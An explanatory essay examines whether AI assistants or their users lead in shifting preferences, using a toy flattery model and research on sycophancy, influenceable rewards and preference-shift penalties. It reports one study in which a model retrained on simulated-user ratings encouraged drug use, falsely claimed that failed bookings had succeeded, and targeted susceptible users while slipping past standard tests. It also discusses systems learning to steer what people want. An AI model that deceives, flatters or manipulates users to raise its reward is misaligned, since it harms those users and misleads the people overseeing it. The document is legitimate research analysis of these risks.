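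People's behaviour can also change separately from their attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI increased the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most didn't consistently change behaviour most. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. When people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect.

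### Why there is no single speed ratio

Whether people or the assistant change faster depends on what is changing. A user can try dozens of prompts before OpenAI replaces ChatGPT's default model, so prompts usually change faster than the model. Opinions can change more slowly than the model. During the ten months that typically passed before Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again, a developer on OpenAI's recent schedule would have replaced its default model about four times. Which side has the chance to lead may therefore differ between prompts and opinions, even for the same person and assistant.

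The intervals in the table also don't give a value for τ, because they show when a developer releases something new but not how close the new version comes to a best response. People's opinions don't move in regular steps, since they can jump during a conversation and then drift back for months.

Researchers have the least evidence about deeper values, such as how much someone cares about security or independence. These values probably change more slowly than opinions on particular policies, but a short experiment can't show how an assistant affects them over several years. Frequent model updates make such effects harder to study. Yakura and colleagues could trace ChatGPT's influence on speech partly because GPT-3.5 dominated the market for about 18 months. None of the default models that OpenAI introduced and replaced between December 2025 and October 2026 lasted much longer than three months.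 A researcher could give participants the same model for years, but the participants would still encounter newer ones elsewhere.

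## Who leads between an assistant and the people it serves?

Assistants can change faster than people's opinions, which gives people a chance to lead, but each user has too little effect on the next model to take that chance. It's less clear whether a developer that updates its assistant quickly can still lead its users. The following toy model, with invented numbers, only illustrates the question.

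### A toy model of preferences and style

Let θ be the assistant's style, for example how much it flatters people, and let p be how much flattery people want on average. Without the assistant, p would settle at 0. With it, p changes slowly according to

dp/dt = −a·p + b·(θ − p), with b = 3a.

The weight a pulls people back to 0, and the weight b pulls them towards whatever the assistant gives them. If θ stays fixed, p ends up at ¾θ. The assistant's loss is

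L = ½(θ − p)² + 0.05(1 − p)².

The first term is the loss from giving people a style they don't want. The second term falls as p approaches 1, perhaps because people who like flattery use the assistant more. The developer can change θ at any time.

Suppose first that the developer trains only on current preferences. Training then treats p as fixed, so it ignores the second term and sets θ = p. The assistant no longer pulls on people's preferences, so p returns to 0 as it would without an assistant.

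Now suppose the developer picks the style with the lowest loss after preferences have moved. Substituting p = ¾θ gives a loss of ½(θ/4)² + 0.05(1 − ¾θ)², which is lowest at θ ≈ 0.63 and p ≈ 0.47. The assistant stays slightly more flattering than people currently want. Matching their taste would lower the loss at first, but p would then drift back towards 0.

In the third case, the developer again trains on current preferences, but the feedback overshoots them by 0.1, so θ = p + 0.1. People move towards the new style, the next update moves ahead of them again, and p settles at 0.3. In general, the shift is the overshoot multiplied by b/a.

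| What the training uses | Style θ | Preference p | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Feedback that overshoots current preferences by 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| Loss after preferences have moved | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.026 |

The assistant updates equally fast in all three cases, so fast updating doesn't by itself prevent influence. In the last row, the assistant could update at any moment but still leads, because its objective covers the slower change in preferences. In the middle row nobody leads, yet the loss falls 87% as much as it does when there is a leader.

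### How far ahead does the objective have to look?

The best policy can move p even when the objective covers only part of the change. Suppose the developer minimises total loss over time but discounts the future at rate r, so its horizon is roughly 1/r. The best policy then brings p to 0.9a/(r + 1.9a). Without an assistant, preferences move 63% of the way to 0 in a time 1/a. If the developer's horizon is ten times that long, p reaches 0.45. It reaches 0.31 if the two times are equal, and 0.08 if the horizon is one tenth as long.

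In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result for a person who can switch permanently from one set of preferences to another. If the system can eventually earn a higher average reward from the changed person than from the unchanged one, causing the change is optimal over a long enough horizon. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and the first exposure lowers the system's reward by 100 points. It also makes him value each further exposure at 100 points, so from the third step the system's total reward is higher than if it had not influenced him.

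They also show that a shorter horizon can make things worse. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system can learn to avoid it only if its horizon extends past the first click. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. The toy model's first case excludes this problem by assuming that the style with the best immediate result is the one people currently want.

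### Short horizons that turn out to be long

A developer may wrongly believe that it trains only for immediate results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a learner that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises the present reward by ½ and lowers the next one by 1. Training counted only the present reward, so the learner should have defected, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

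Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners now often cooperated. A learner that has been cooperating collects the benefits of its earlier moves, so it scores better when the outer loop compares learners. More frequent selection made cooperation more common, so a faster loop is not necessarily more short-sighted.

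Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, with 20 learners in each of 20 runs. The outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The drift was built into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can amplify it. For assistants, the closest equivalent is a developer that trains each version on ratings of single answers but keeps whichever version retains the most users. Selecting versions this way could favour those that change what people want, even if none was trained to do so.

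The remedy they tried, *context swapping*, moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. It reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in the simple tests, except in some runs with small populations and very frequent selection, but it didn't work well in the recommender simulation.

Retraining can lengthen the horizon without any outer loop. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that always shows the video predicted to lead to the most watch time over the whole session, as YouTube did in 2016. It plans only one step ahead, but the length of a session depends on what it recommends later, and every retraining updates the predictions to reflect that. They prove that, with accurate enough predictions, repeated retraining converges to the policy that a long-horizon planner would choose. Real predictions are less accurate and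 real users change for other reasons, so actual systems may fall well short of that policy. Still, the period that the metric covers may be a better guide to a system's horizon than how far ahead it plans.

### Does user feedback overshoot?

People's immediate ratings seem to favour flattery. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers, and rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher.

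That alone doesn't show an overshoot, because people may simply like being flattered. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. In one study, 228 people were asked what support they wanted when they needed advice, and they wanted much less emotional support and validation from an AI system than from someone close to them. In a separate study, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. So people's choices after a short chat differ from what people say they want beforehand, and it isn't clear that either is their real preference.

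Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, which bears on whether b is positive. Participants either discussed personal matters every other day with one of the three assistants or had no assistant. People generally preferred to discuss such matters with friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic assistant than among users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic assistant were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with others.

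This is good evidence that an assistant's style can shift a preference. But the shift appeared early and then persisted, so the trial doesn't show how far it would go over years. The assistants also kept the same style throughout, so the trial didn't test how people's preferences would change an assistant in turn.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model was almost entirely harmless at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use, agreeing with extreme political views and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

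In a later run of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while it treated everyone else appropriately. The toy model's single average p would hide this difference. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harm too.

These conversations lasted one or two turns, so the harm didn't depend on long-term planning. Horizons of up to ten steps made little difference, but Williams and colleagues think their training method was too unstable at that length to be a fair test. The study's main weakness is that other language models played the users. These simulated users also mostly rated answers by fixed rules, so the model exploited their preferences without having to change them.

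Developers usually train an assistant on a *preference model* rather than on raw ratings. A preference model predicts which answers people will favour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested whether such a model gives higher scores to answers that could weaken people's control over their own decisions, such as a direct verdict on a question of personal values. It sometimes did, but less strongly than raw user feedback would suggest. The overshoot may therefore be smaller in ordinary training than in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

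### Should developers retrain often, or at fixed intervals?

Frequent retraining on immediate feedback lets an assistant keep up with people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that values change with culture, generations and sudden events, and that current alignment methods ignore this. An outdated assistant can also limit how much people change. In the toy model, if a developer matches the style to current taste and then leaves it alone until people have settled, their preference falls by only a quarter before the next update. Continuous updating would let it return to 0.

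But frequent retraining repeats any overshoot. It also doesn't reverse changes that have already happened in people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that retraining Bob's assistant after he has become a conspiracy theorist would just record that he now wants conspiracy theories.

Fixed intervals between releases slow this process down. Suppose p starts at 0 and feedback overshoots by 0.1. After a time 1/a, p has risen to 0.19 with continuous updating, but only to 0.07 with a single release kept for the whole period. The final shift is 0.3 with either schedule, so the interval only gives the developer longer to notice the problem. Fixed intervals also slow recovery. If the developer corrects the feedback once p has reached 0.3, p falls to 0.11 in the same time with continuous updating, but only to 0.23 if the developer keeps one release matched to the old taste.

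A developer using long intervals could also learn to lead without intending to. If it compares releases by engagement at the end of each interval, the comparison includes people's reaction to each release. Fixed intervals are therefore safer for finding faults than for choosing between versions by long-run engagement.

*MONA* (2025) offers a way to keep the training horizon short without giving up all foresight. The system optimises its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, so training does little to reinforce a long-term strategy whose value the overseer can't see. But the overseer now provides the foresight and chooses the direction. If the overseer works for the developer and approves of styles that raise p, people's preferences can still end up near the leader's outcome.

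### Can a penalty limit the shift?

A developer could also penalise changes in preferences directly, but it would have to predict them first. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. As a baseline, they used the changes that would occur if the recommender chose at random. In a simulation, a long-horizon recommender drove users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-horizon one did the same to a lesser degree. On a measure of departure from the baseline, the long-horizon system scored 35% worse than the short-horizon one, which scored 40% worse than a system with the penalty. The penalised system still generated engagement. Real users' preferences may be harder to predict than those of simulated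 users.

In the toy model, adding a penalty of ½ · 0.21 · p² to the leader's loss halves the shift, from 0.47 to 0.24. The same penalty has no effect on the naive assistant whose feedback overshoots, because its training treats p as fixed, which makes the penalty a constant. The penalty works only if the developer anticipates how people will react, and a model that can predict their reactions would be just as useful for steering them.

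*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a budget for total influence over a period and a cap on the shift in any single step, both relative to a baseline. In the toy model, the per-step cap alone would only slow the drift. Limiting the eventual shift is more demanding. To keep p within 0.2 of where it would otherwise settle, the assistant's style could exceed current taste by no more than 0.067 in the long run.

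The most serious objection to both proposals is that they can block changes people would welcome. Krueger and colleagues often prefer to remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences rather than give it an incentive to preserve them, because a system with an incentive to preserve them might oppose a change that came from a good argument. The baseline is also hard to define for assistants. One can simulate a random recommender, but it's unclear what a person would want in a world without assistants when most of their colleagues use one.

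### Does it help to ask people later?

Delaying feedback can correct an overshoot caused by mistaken expectations. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some shopping assistants on ratings given right after the conversation. They trained others on ratings given after the evaluator saw a simulation of what the customer would buy and whether it would meet the customer's needs. A language model played the evaluator during training.

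They then tested the assistants on 200 real people, who rated them from 1 to 5, once after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether the product met their requirements. Buying a product that failed the requirements had a utility of −1, and buying the cheapest one that met them had a utility of 1.

| Training feedback | Immediate rating | Later rating | True utility | Share who regretted buying |
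|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, so a developer that looked only at those would have missed a large difference. In the simulation, the assistant also gains nothing by misleading people about outcomes, because the outcome the evaluator sees doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed. A false claim that a television has 8K resolution is much easier to expose than the effect of a year of flattery, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations.

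A longer delay can also give people's preferences time to change, so that they judge the assistant by preferences it helped to create. In the shopping study, people learned new facts but presumably wanted the same television. In the toy model, people who start at 0 would call the leader's style 0.63 too flattering at first, but only 0.16 too flattering after they have adapted. Training on the later answers would therefore reward the assistant for changing people. The best delay is probably long enough for people to see what happened but too short for their preferences to change. A developer could also ask at both times and investigate any differences between the answers.

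### Whose preferences should count?

People sometimes use an assistant because they want their preferences to change. A student may hope to start enjoying mathematics, and someone in therapy may hope to stop wanting a drink. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe Diana, whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise when she is tired and would rather be left alone. Once she has more energy, she is glad of the nudges. They gave this example the same numbers as the one about Bob and the conspiracy theories. Many people would approve of the trainer but object to what happens to Bob, so no formula that uses only those numbers can give the right answer in both cases.

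They compare eight possible objectives, which differ in whose preferences count.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those at the end | Ignores what the person wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | Those at the start | Can lock people in |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
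| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Those at present, one step at a time | Allows clickbait and limits ability |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

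The choice makes a large difference in the toy model. If people's loss is half the squared distance between the style and their preference, the leader's style gives them a loss of 0.012 by their final preferences and 0.199, 16 times as much, by their initial ones.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person would prefer the system's behaviour to inaction. In another example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either one. Bob's two versions disagree about whether any influence is acceptable, so the assistant has to leave him alone.

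Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective will work everywhere, but they find it somewhat reassuring that people help one another acceptably without one. Their paper opens with a case an assistant could easily face. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, the earlier Alice has led the later one. If it places the order, it follows her current preferences, as the naive assistant in the toy model does, and she loses the commitment she asked it to enforce.
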